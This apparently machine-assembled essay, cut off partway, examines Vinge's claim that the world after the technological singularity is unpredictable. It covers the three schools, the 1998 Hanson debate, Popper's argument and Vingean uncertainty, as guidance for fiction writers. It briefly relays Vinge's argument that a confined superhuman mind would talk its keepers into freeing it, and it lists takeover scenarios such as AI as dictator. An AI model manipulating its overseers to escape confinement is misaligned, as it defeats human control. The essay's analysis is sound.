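# How writers can tell concrete stories about the singularity if it is unpredictable

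## Where the claim of unpredictability comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition that would follow the creation of minds more intelligent than any human's. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form. He held that nobody living before the transition can know what the world will be like after it. In 1995 he told *Wired* that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and in 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

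Writers, including Vinge, have described the world after the singularity anyway. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), his main essay on the subject, Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies" to offer for what happens a month or two after the event. Yet in its last section he describes minds that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* describes technology accelerating "off the map" into unpredictable regions, then names more than a dozen novels and stories about it. A recent policy paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warns of a "disorienting range of developments" and lists several to prepare for, including new weapons of mass destruction and races to grab resources in space. Whether these writers contradict themselves depends on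 what exactly the claim of unpredictability is and how good the argument for it is.

### A story nobody could write

Vinge met the problem as a writer about twenty years before he named it. He wrote the story "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a high-school senior, according to the Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). The magazine *Analog* printed it in 1966. Its hero is a chimpanzee that experimenters have given human intelligence by linking its brain to a computer. A human author can write a character with human intelligence. The obvious sequel would have followed the first human to get the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. He did once try something similar, and *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

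Campbell was making a point about craft, that no author can portray a mind much better than the author's own. Vinge took the point much further when he recalled the letter in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. He had picked a technology and extrapolated it in a straight line, as writers of hard science fiction (the branch of the genre that tries to respect known science) normally do. After a step or two he reached a mind superior to his own and could extrapolate no further. Vinge reasoned that if such minds come to exist outside fiction, everyone who extrapolates will reach the same limit, and human history will pass beyond human understanding. He compared the human position to that of a dog, which could never predict television however hard it tried, though Mark Twain could have.

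Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He published the idea the next January in a column for *Omni*, a popular science magazine. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* cites that column as the earliest example of the word in this sense. In it, Vinge compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and concluded that a writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

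Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, explains the comparison with a black hole. A black hole's gravity is so strong that not even light can escape from inside a boundary called the event horizon. At the centre is the singularity, where the known laws of physics can't be used to predict what happens. Brand also quotes a line from Vinge's mid-1980s fiction that describes the singularity as a place where extrapolation fails and new models must take over that are "beyond our intelligence". The last phrase matters most, because science replaces its models all the time, and a future that only required new ones would be an ordinary research problem.

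### The argument of 1993

Vinge wrote the 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In it he set out his reasoning at length, in four steps.

Vinge begins with four ways that superhuman minds might arise. Computers might become intelligent in their own right; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; the link between person and machine might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved remarkably steadily for decades, so he expected one of them to succeed within a generation.

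The second step is that faster minds would speed up progress. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests a variation by whether its bearer lives or dies. Humans can test an idea by imagining what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster could, among other things, make a more intelligent mind in less time than the previous one took.

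Third, Vinge infers from this how large the change would be. The closest precedent he finds is the rise of humans among the animals, and he expects a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Fourth, he concludes that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded".

Vinge cited his fellow science fiction writers as evidence that the effect was already showing. He reported that more and more writers of hard science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier writers could set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led to the unknowable soon. First galactic empires and then even interplanetary ones became too distant to imagine, because superhuman minds would probably arrive before anyone could build them. This testimony shows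 that extending present technology while keeping characters of human intelligence in charge stops working at some point, but it leaves open whether other methods do better.

Vinge named two forerunners. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in his obituary *John von Neumann* (1958), recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought that von Neumann meant very fast but ordinary progress, and that Good recognized the runaway process but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge himself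 considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature of the singularity.

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. He illustrates the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which probably wouldn't arrive at a human insight even after a thousand subjective years. The claim of unpredictability needs the strong kind, because humans could also reach the conclusions of a merely fast mind, given long enough. But Vinge then says that the best guesses about the world after the singularity will come from thinking about strong superhumanity, so even in his most famous statement of the problem he thought some guesses were better than others.

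Taking "unknowable" literally also undermines Vinge's argument, because its second step predicts that superhuman minds would speed up progress and build more intelligent successors. If nothing at all could be known about what such minds would do, there would be no basis for that prediction or for the runaway that depends on it.

### Three schools

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" had taken on meanings well beyond Vinge's. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine, including the point where growth starts to slow down and the point where it becomes infinite. He noted that Vinge's own essay mixes several of them. He also found three main groups among the nine and credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first noticing these groups in 1998.

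The best-known account of the three schools is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer and researcher. Yudkowsky (2007) gives each school a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, fairly precisely. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
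| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past, well beyond better gadgets. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, one must be at least as intelligent as it is. The future after its creation is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology. If technology can produce better intelligence, the loop closes and drives itself. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent soon reaches superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

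The core claims support one another. If change accelerates, machines that surpass human intelligence may well arrive sooner than intuition suggests. Those machines can then build technology that increases intelligence further, which would accelerate change again and make the future different in kind from the past.

The strong claims contradict one another, as Yudkowsky shows with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Suppose a forecaster extends that curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, to predict what the world will then be able to do. This conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also conflicts with the strong intelligence-explosion claim because the curve records the pace of human engineers, and progress should outpace it once minds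 that work at the speed of transistors take over the engineering. Yudkowsky's example doesn't cover the conflict between the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims themselves. A prediction that AI will rise quickly to superintelligence is a prediction about what smarter-than-human minds will bring about, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out.

These conflicts all arise after the first smarter-than-human mind appears. Before then, a forecaster can predict from smooth curves and still believe that an intelligence explosion, or a horizon past which prediction fails, will come later.

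The event-horizon school matters most to writers, and it makes a mild claim and a strong one. The mild claim, which is its core, is that the world after the transition is harder to understand than past futures were, in kind as well as in degree. The strong claim is that nothing about that world can be known in advance. Vinge moved between the two. He told *Wired* and Blaschke that the far side is unknowable, but in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his slides for a conference two years after the Blaschke interview, he called it "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He also explained there that he used "singularity" in its mathematical sense, as a place where some regularity is lost and nothing need become infinite. People were already debating in 1998 how much unpredictability to accept. The question matters to writers because a future that is only "less knowable" leaves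 them material to work with.

### The puzzle as an argument

Yudkowsky's complaint about most other definitions of the singularity is that they lack separate premises and conclusions. The case against telling concrete stories about the far side can have both. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Minds more intelligent than any human's will come to exist.
2. Once they exist, their choices will settle everything important that happens.
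3. Nobody can predict the choices of a mind more intelligent than their own.
4. If nobody can predict the choices that settle an outcome, nobody can predict anything about the outcome.
5. A concrete story about the future is worth telling only if its author can predict the events in it.

Premises 1 to 4 imply the strong claim that nobody today can predict anything important about the world after the transition. With premise 5, they also imply that no concrete story about that world is worth telling.

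The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to tell such a story has to reject a premise, and some premises are less secure than others. Vinge himself considered how premise 1 might fail. His 2005 slides include a possible law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount, so decades of exponential growth in chips would produce only slow, linear gains in what programs can do, and machines might never wake up. A writer who rejects premise 1 in this way can describe the future, but that future won't include a singularity.

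Vinge stressed premise 2 in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes. He said the future would be in some sense unknowable because the "creative impetus" would no longer come from humans. But "everything important" is a broad claim, since a superhuman mind does not choose physical limits such as the speed of light, and its choices must fit within them.

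Premise 3 rests on a short argument from LessWrong, a forum and reference site on reasoning and AI. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you could do the same thing yourself, which would make you a superintelligence, and you are not one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew where it would move in every position could play as well as it did. Both versions rule out predicting every choice the superior mind makes, so they prove that some of its choices are unpredictable. It does not follow that all of them are, or even all the important ones, as the strong claim requires.

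Premise 4 looks weaker still. A casual chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict with some confidence who will win. More generally, according to the LessWrong entry, someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict that it would probably achieve them, but not how. That prediction depends on knowing the goals.

According to Premise 5, every account of the future is a forecast, but accounts of the future come in several kinds. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, define a prediction broadly, as anything that constrains our expectation of the future. The most familiar type is "At date X, Y will happen", but a statement that rules something out also counts. For example, anyone who accepts the conservation of energy can rule out every future that contains a perpetual-motion machine.

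A **forecast** is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges will be unable to tell it from a human in conversation. A forecast like that can be proved wrong if the event hasn't happened by the given date.

A **scenario** is a concrete account of one way events could go, and its author need not think it likely. Vinge's 1993 essay includes a short one in which researchers adjust a few parameters in a program and it wakes up, though all earlier versions were inert. Vinge never said it would happen in just this way, so the scenario hasn't failed if the first superhuman mind arises differently. Armstrong and Sotala use the word more narrowly, for a claim about what follows if certain conditions hold. Their example, from the economist Robin Hanson, is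 that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.

A claim of the form "if A happens, B follows" is a **conditional claim**, and it can be sound even when A is improbable. Vinge used one to argue against confining a superhuman mind. He wrote that if its keepers think a million times more slowly than it does, then within some years of its own time it will come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. At that ratio, a year for the mind is about half a minute for its keepers. A reader can accept the inference while doubting that anyone will ever build such a prison, and without knowing what the advice would be.

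## Deciding how much unpredictability to accept

An author setting a story after the singularity has to choose between the strong claim, that nobody can know anything about that world in advance, and the mild claim, that it is only harder to understand. Robin Hanson organised the fullest argument over this choice in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic for long, so Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good were invited but sent nothing.

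Thirteen people commented, and Vinge answered each of them. For two weeks that September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), by Finney, Hanson and colleagues, collects fifteen of the messages. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted several of the commentaries in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

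Vinge noticed that these critics largely accepted that someone could build a mind equal to a human's, which people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted. They objected instead to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Three claims under one word

In his commentary, Nick Bostrom separates three ideas that Vinge's word "singularity" had combined. **Verticality** is the idea that technological progress will become so fast that its curve is nearly vertical. **Superintelligence** is the creation of minds smarter than humans. **Unpredictability** is the idea that nobody can foresee what comes after the singularity. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but someone could accept the first two and reject the last, as Bostrom was inclined to do. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because doing so tended to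 create a "mental block".

Bostrom pointed out that Unpredictability is a strong claim. It means that people do not know much about the world after the singularity, which few would dispute, and also that they cannot find out. Anyone convinced of this could not anticipate how their actions now would affect that world, so they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, or to prefer funding safety research to sabotaging it.

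This doesn't prove the strong claim false, because the truth might be discouraging. But very few people who write about the singularity are willing to accept what the claim implies. Vinge didn't accept it when he told the philosopher Max More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one, since that is a judgement about which path leads to better outcomes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't accept it either. It describes the challenges ahead as forks in the road and urges people to prepare for them, which makes sense only if people can see roughly where some of the roads lead.

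Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, calls an event predictable to the extent that people have reason to consider some outcomes more probable than others. Few predictions are certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very probable. By Nielsen's standard, the strong claim is extreme because it requires all outcomes after the transition to be equally probable.

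Mitchell Porter, another commentator, closed the selected posts with a joke that takes the strong claim literally. He claimed to have discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He said the flips had confirmed that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans and would not uplift them, but that it was still uncertain whether it would leave them alone.

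Even using Porter's coin takes more knowledge than the strong claim allows, because an author first has to list the possible outcomes, and an author who knows nothing has no basis for choosing one list over another. If the list is "humans survive" and "humans die out", survival gets a probability of one half. If it is "humans survive on Earth", "humans survive elsewhere" and "humans die out", survival gets two thirds, though nobody has learned anything.

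### Goldfish, butterflies and fog

Vinge supported the strong claim mainly by analogy, saying that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson objected that this ranks all minds on a single scale, where none can understand anything about a mind much higher up. The sciences of mind describe intelligence along many dimensions. In theories of language, logic and computation, the sharpest divide also lies elsewhere, between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones.

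Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly, whereas humans can, and also know a good deal about minds in general. He allowed that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that humans could not develop them, or understand them if someone else explained them. He gave the example of quantum computers, which people had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious work. He added that groups of people already understand things that none of their members understands alone.

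Damien Sullivan, also a commentator, made a similar argument from computer science. Many people seem able to act as universal Turing machines, which can carry out, step by step, any procedure that a computer can. If so, a superhuman mind differs from a human one in degree, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes, and not in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Sullivan concluded that a broad-minded person could understand anything such a mind did, "given time and data".

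That condition matters because a proof that takes ten thousand years to read is useless in practice, even if people could understand it in principle. Understanding something is also different from predicting it. A student can follow a proof that she would never have found, and Hanson and Sullivan mostly describe humans in the student's position, with the superhuman mind already there to study or to explain itself. They give good reasons to think that people would understand more of such a mind than a goldfish understands of us, but authors have to write before it exists, so they also need some way to anticipate what it will say.

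Hal Finney, a regular on the list, came closer to the author's problem. In one of the selected posts he asked whether even insects are as ignorant of humans as the analogy assumes. Insects probably understand nothing in the human sense, so he considered the working model of the world built into their behaviour. A butterfly's model includes the rule that large moving things are dangerous. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so the rule is a correct prediction about humans, at the only level of detail the butterfly uses. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better and thrive by living close to humans. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

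The comparison helps less than it first appears to, because natural selection fitted the butterfly's rule to large animals over millions of years, and humans have had no comparable experience with superhuman minds. The rule also fails where it matters most to insects. It helps them escape a hand or a net but not an insecticide, and nothing in an insect's model of the world could represent a chemical factory. An author who takes Finney's side can therefore expect to get some broad patterns right and to miss whole kinds of events.

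Hanson saw no sharp horizon in the future, only vision that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". New kinds of mind, including human minds copied into computers and sped up, might thicken the fog somewhat. In a fog, nearby things are clearer than distant ones, so an author can say more about the first year after the transition than about the hundredth, and can state less confidence about later events. Hanson also used Vinge's fiction against him. Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* features the Tines, doglike aliens whose packs each form a single mind. Vinge had invented them by thinking carefully with present-day concepts of mind, the same concepts that had first suggested to him how strange the future might be.

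### What Vinge kept and what he gave up

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "level-headed view of superhumanity" like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

Vinge was tempted by the view that a superhuman mind might be built like a human one, on a much larger scale. Little of the human mind is conscious, and people rely on unconscious processes for a great deal, including creativity. A superhuman mind might likewise have a self-aware part no more intelligent than a person, supported by an enormous amount of unconscious processing. From the outside, it would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. In the terms Vinge borrowed from Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a collection of many simpler agents, the self-aware part would be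 the agent at the top.

Vinge credited two big influences with changing his mind. In a message of 16 September in the selected posts, he listed what had impressed him since his 1993 essay. One was the evolution of computer systems made of very many small, distributed parts. The other was "Metaman", the biophysicist Gregory Stock's name for a superorganism made of humanity and its machines. Vinge thought a transition of that kind would probably be very gentle, and recalled that somebody in the audience in 1982 had said it happened centuries ago.

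Sullivan agreed with the audience member. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and a chief executive already bases decisions on more processing than any human mind could do. On this view, people have long lived with superhuman organisations, and novelists write about them by writing about the people in charge. The same method would work for Vinge's creature, up to a point. An author could portray its self-aware part convincingly without having any idea what advice that part would receive from the levels below it.

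Vinge continued to defend a "mild form" of his claim without reservation. He held that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that if it comes to exist, it will yield forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

In a post of 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object to the new wording. But he still questioned the timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that a billion more years of technology might produce a world that is very hard to envision now. Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson wanted an argument for that. Nine days later he still didn't have one, and he gave up. As far as he could tell, "singularity" now meant only that "big changes will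 come when we get superhumans".

This is a fair complaint about a theory of economic growth, since the mild claim gives no rate or date. The claim is still useful to an author because it rules out treating the transition as another invention like the railway, which changed how people lived but left them the same kind of creature. Hanson's point about timing is useful too. If strangeness depends on how much development has happened, an author writing about a fast transition reaches the hardest material within a few years of its start, while a slow one provides decades of fairly understandable events.

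Hanson also asked Vinge to rebuke his own admirers. The word "unknowable" had stopped many capable people from thinking past a certain point, and the admirers regularly rebuked anyone who tried. Hanson cited Anders Sandberg, who had complained that many discussions end with the statement that "we cannot predict anything" about the world after the singularity. Sandberg compared this to believers ending an inquiry by invoking the will of God, and thought it also made people feel helpless before something they took to be inevitable. Vinge did not rebuke anyone, but he agreed with Hanson on the practical question. Despite his intuition, he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and he wrote that if the transition is slow, it is "a matter of life and death that we do so".

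### Unpredictable to whom?

Debates about unpredictability often leave out who is doing the predicting. The roboticist Hans Moravec raised this with Vinge at the 1982 AI conference, as Vinge recalled in a 2008 interview with the entrepreneur David Orban, which appears in Orban (2024), *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He thought that people who took part in the change would grow more intelligent as it went on, and so would find it smooth and intelligible. "I intend to ride that curve", he said, and he expected to see quite clearly what was going on.

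Michael Lorrey developed the same thought on the mailing list in 1998. He described the singularity as the horizon of a person's vision of the future. People who become more intelligent can see further, so the horizon moves ahead of them and nobody ever reaches it. Vinge replied on 19 September, in another of the selected posts. He agreed that "horizon" would be the better word for a person who became greater than human, but he kept "singularity" for two reasons. First, the ordinary human mind was flexible enough to absorb the changes beyond past technological horizons, while this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same person walks towards it and arrives. Vinge compared the change to an embryo's growth into a child. The child in some sense includes the embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo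 had travelled to a new place and found it intelligible.

In 2008 Vinge still said he was more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. He added that the point might be moot "if, as we go there, we become smarter ourselves".

Moravec is probably right about the participants, provided that they remain the same people throughout. That doesn't help an author much, because the author has to describe the later part of the curve from the earlier part. A narrator who lives through the singularity may find everything clear, but the author must still invent the narrator's thoughts, so John W. Campbell's objection to Vinge's unwritten sequel applies again. Moravec's remark does correct the usual claim that "the singularity is unpredictable", which doesn't specify to whom or when. An event is unpredictable relative to what a particular person knows at a particular time. For an author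 working today, the claim means that the singularity is unpredictable to a human of ordinary intelligence now.

### "By definition"

People often say that the singularity is unpredictable *by definition*, and some definitions do include this. Cannon's *Technological Singularity* defines it as a time when change becomes so rapid that humans, "as we now are", lose any practical capacity for prediction or control. A 1998 list message, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, counts unknowability among the features that made its writer's idea recognizable as an instance of Vinge's.

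In his commentary, Bostrom imagined that superintelligence arrives and progress becomes nearly vertical, but the results are much as somebody had predicted. We could then say either that no singularity occurred, or that one did and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice purely verbal, but thought it worth settling so that people do not talk past one another.

If the singularity is unpredictable by definition, then "the singularity is unpredictable" is true in the same way as "bachelors are unmarried." No event could refute it, and it gives no information about what superhuman AI would do. The predictable outcome in Bostrom's example would show only that no singularity in this sense had happened. If unpredictability is instead a claim about the consequences of superhuman intelligence, it is informative, but the same outcome would refute it, and those who believe it need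 evidence.

Using both meanings in one argument causes problems. Someone might argue that superhuman AI is coming, that its arrival is the singularity, that the singularity is unpredictable by definition, and that therefore nobody can predict what happens after superhuman AI arrives. The second step defines the singularity as the arrival of superhuman AI, and the third defines it as the failure of prediction. The argument assumes that the first causes the second, which is what it was supposed to establish. An author who is told "you can't write about that, it's unpredictable by definition" can reply that the story is about superhuman AI, and that readers can decide afterwards whether it also counts as the singularity.

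It is also hard to stay consistent after building unpredictability into the definition. Cannon defines the singularity by the loss of prediction, but two sentences later makes a quite informative prediction that it would probably lead either to human extinction or to humanity's transformation into something superhuman.

Vinge himself later described the singularity without mentioning unpredictability, calling it simply "the rise of superhuman intelligence via technology" in an interview with the philosopher Marshall in *time will tell*. Recent philosophy mostly leaves unpredictability out as well. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a 2024 paper, requires any singularity hypothesis to include a specific quantity, a claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Someone could accept both claims and still predict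 the discontinuity in detail.

Other philosophers have criticized the concept of the singularity itself. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, says it has no clear definition and adopts one in which artificial or enhanced minds overtake ordinary humans. He then discusses twelve scenarios compiled by the physicist Max Tegmark, such as AI as a benevolent dictator, a zookeeper or an enslaved god. He suggests that a superintelligence might act out different scenarios in different places, depending on which best served its goals. He could not do this if his definition included unpredictability. Ugar (2025), in *On the "bullshit" of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, dismisses the subject as futuristic hype that draws ethicists away from present harms such as algorithmic discrimination. His objection is about priorities and leaves open how much anyone could foresee.

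An older worry is that the concept of a singularity is incoherent because nothing in the physical world is likely to become infinite. This does not apply to Vinge's sense of "singularity", which requires no infinity. In his sense the concept is coherent, and the failure of a simple model does not prove that nobody can supply a better one.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best general argument for unpredictability as a thesis in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws which allow long-range prophecy. His argument does not depend on AI. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could say today what people will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. So nobody can predict the course of history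 insofar as it depends on new knowledge. Popper held that calculating machines and whole societies cannot predict their own future results either.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation in the Stone Age. One speaker predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker explains the rim, the spokes and the hub, and by doing so invents the wheel, so the invention is no longer in the future.

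This rules out forecasting the content of a discovery that nobody has made, or any event that depends on that content. Popper said that it still allows some social predictions. Economists, for instance, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. An author can also describe a discovery's effects without explaining how it works. A writer in 1900 who knew nothing about penicillin could have supposed that doctors would one day cure most bacterial infections, and worked out that more children would survive and surgery would become safer. She would probably have missed antibiotic resistance, because it depends on how the cure works.

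Popper's argument applies to any period in which people learn things, so it doesn't set a special limit on prediction at the arrival of superhuman intelligence. If the transition packs a thousand years of discoveries into ten, a story set ten years after it has as many unknowns as a story set a thousand years ahead would otherwise have had. That is a difference of degree. The mild claim asserts a difference in kind, which would have to come from changes in those who make and use the discoveries, such as the loss of desires that an author in 1900 could take for granted, like patients' wish to live.

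*Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list message of July 1998, distinguishes failing to predict the future from being unable to imagine its possibilities at all. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, nor could people in 1898 predict 1998, and the message treats being wrong about such things as a science-fiction writer's business. Popper's argument concerns prediction, but Vinge was worried about the inability to imagine. A writer who leaves a mechanism blank has at least imagined that something goes there, which a writer facing Vinge's problem could not do.

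### A test for individual sentences

Deciding how much unpredictability to accept is easier one sentence at a time than for a whole story at once. A writer can go through the draft and ask three questions about each sentence that describes the world after the transition.

1. Does it make one outcome more probable than another? If so, the strong claim forbids it, however vague it is.
2. Does it give the content of an undiscovered idea, or say what it is like to be a superhuman mind? If so, even under the mild claim it can stand only as invention.
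3. What does it rest on, and would that still hold if everyone in the story were far more intelligent than the author? If it would, the mild claim lets the author assert the sentence with whatever confidence the reason deserves.

The part of the second question about experience comes from Bostrom. He pointed out that people might know that a future civilisation would fill space with the greatest possible amount of pleasure, but not know how that pleasure would feel. In that respect, its inhabitants could be as far beyond human understanding as humans are beyond a goldfish's, even if much of their behaviour were predictable.

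| Kind of statement | Example | Strong claim | Mild claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Superhuman minds might merge and split. | Allowed, if it carries no probability | Allowed |
| Comparison | A slow transition is more likely to end well than a fast one. | Forbidden | Allowed, with reasons |
| Exclusion | No mind will send a signal faster than light. | Forbidden | Allowed, and as firm as the physics |
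| Conditional claim | If minds can copy what they know cheaply, less knowledge will die with its owner. | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Effect without mechanism | They will cure most human diseases. | Forbidden | Allowed, with modest confidence |
| Content of a discovery | The cure works in the following way. | Forbidden | Only as invention |
| Inner experience | This is how it feels to have a thousand bodies. | Forbidden | Only as invention |

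A short piece that Vinge attached to his 1998 replies illustrates the test. He had written "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?" for a British science-fiction convention in 1996, and offered it as one "possible flavor of unknowability". He grants that the post-human world is in a sense beyond human knowing, but argues that people fear it because they picture evolution as a fight to the death, and that two other models would fit that world better. One is bacteria, which exchange genes across very different types, so even the losers contribute to later solutions. The other is companies, which also compete, but a failed company's knowledge can survive it, and companies grow and shrink all the time. Vinge imagines a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which large minds form to work on a problem and later break up into smaller ones.

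Vinge's statement that such a world "need not be" cruel asserts only a possibility, so it is consistent even with the strong claim. His statement that the bacterial and corporate models will be "much more appropriate" than the bloody one is a comparison, which the strong claim rules out. The mild claim allows it because the reason behind it would not obviously stop applying to more intelligent minds: where minds can share what they know over fast connections, a defeat need not destroy anything. Vinge never specifies the "extremely complex problem" that the large minds work on. The piece works without that detail, which, by Popper's argument, he could only have invented.

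Writers are most likely to get the third question wrong, because they easily mistake the limits of their imagination for limits on the world. Vinge warned the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that some things people regard as immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part". Writers can also make the opposite mistake and grant superhuman minds too much power. Vinge had once suggested that any goal a human could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity. Nielsen's commentary included clear counterexamples, such as a type of computational problem that mathematicians have proved no computer can solve efficiently, and Vinge accepted that some clear goals would remain unattainable.

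## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

As a character becomes more intelligent, most statements about it become more likely to be wrong, but the character also becomes more likely to succeed. An author who can't work out what a superintelligence would do next may therefore still have good grounds for describing the outcome.

### What the proof covers

John W. Campbell's rejection letter to Vinge has become a rule for novelists, which Yudkowsky phrased as **Vinge's law**: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry on a reference site about making advanced AI safe, lists three ways to bend the rule. An author can plant a useful object chapters before the character needs it, choose only puzzles that the character can solve, or make a clever-sounding plan work when it might well have failed in real life. The science-fiction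 writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks make a character look quicker and luckier than the author, which is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, but they don't supply thoughts that the author could never have had.

*Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Yampolskiy, gives a formal version of the LessWrong argument that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would be one. It is a proof by contradiction, since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Like the informal version, the proof covers only exact actions. The paper defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even when its final goals are known. Someone could guess right half the time, or predict only the general type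 of action, without contradicting the proof. Yampolskiy notes that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and that people predict ordinary physical processes without following individual atoms.

The proof also assumes that the person predicts by thinking. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the non-fiction version of the law, objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true but impractical, because Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. *Vinge's Principle* says only that the designers of such a program can't predict its moves "without machine aid", and it limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses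 already knows every move worth making, so a superintelligence could not surprise them.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

**Vingean uncertainty** means being unsure what a more intelligent agent will do but fairly sure of the result. A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows how this differs from ordinary ignorance.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. If it plays White and you know nothing about openings, you can give each of its 20 possible first moves 5%. Now suppose you play RandomBlue instead, a program that draws its moves by lottery using the probabilities you write down. On every turn, your forecast of RandomBlue's move is the same as your forecast of Deep Blue's would be in that position. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, which plays completely at random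 if you give every legal move the same probability.

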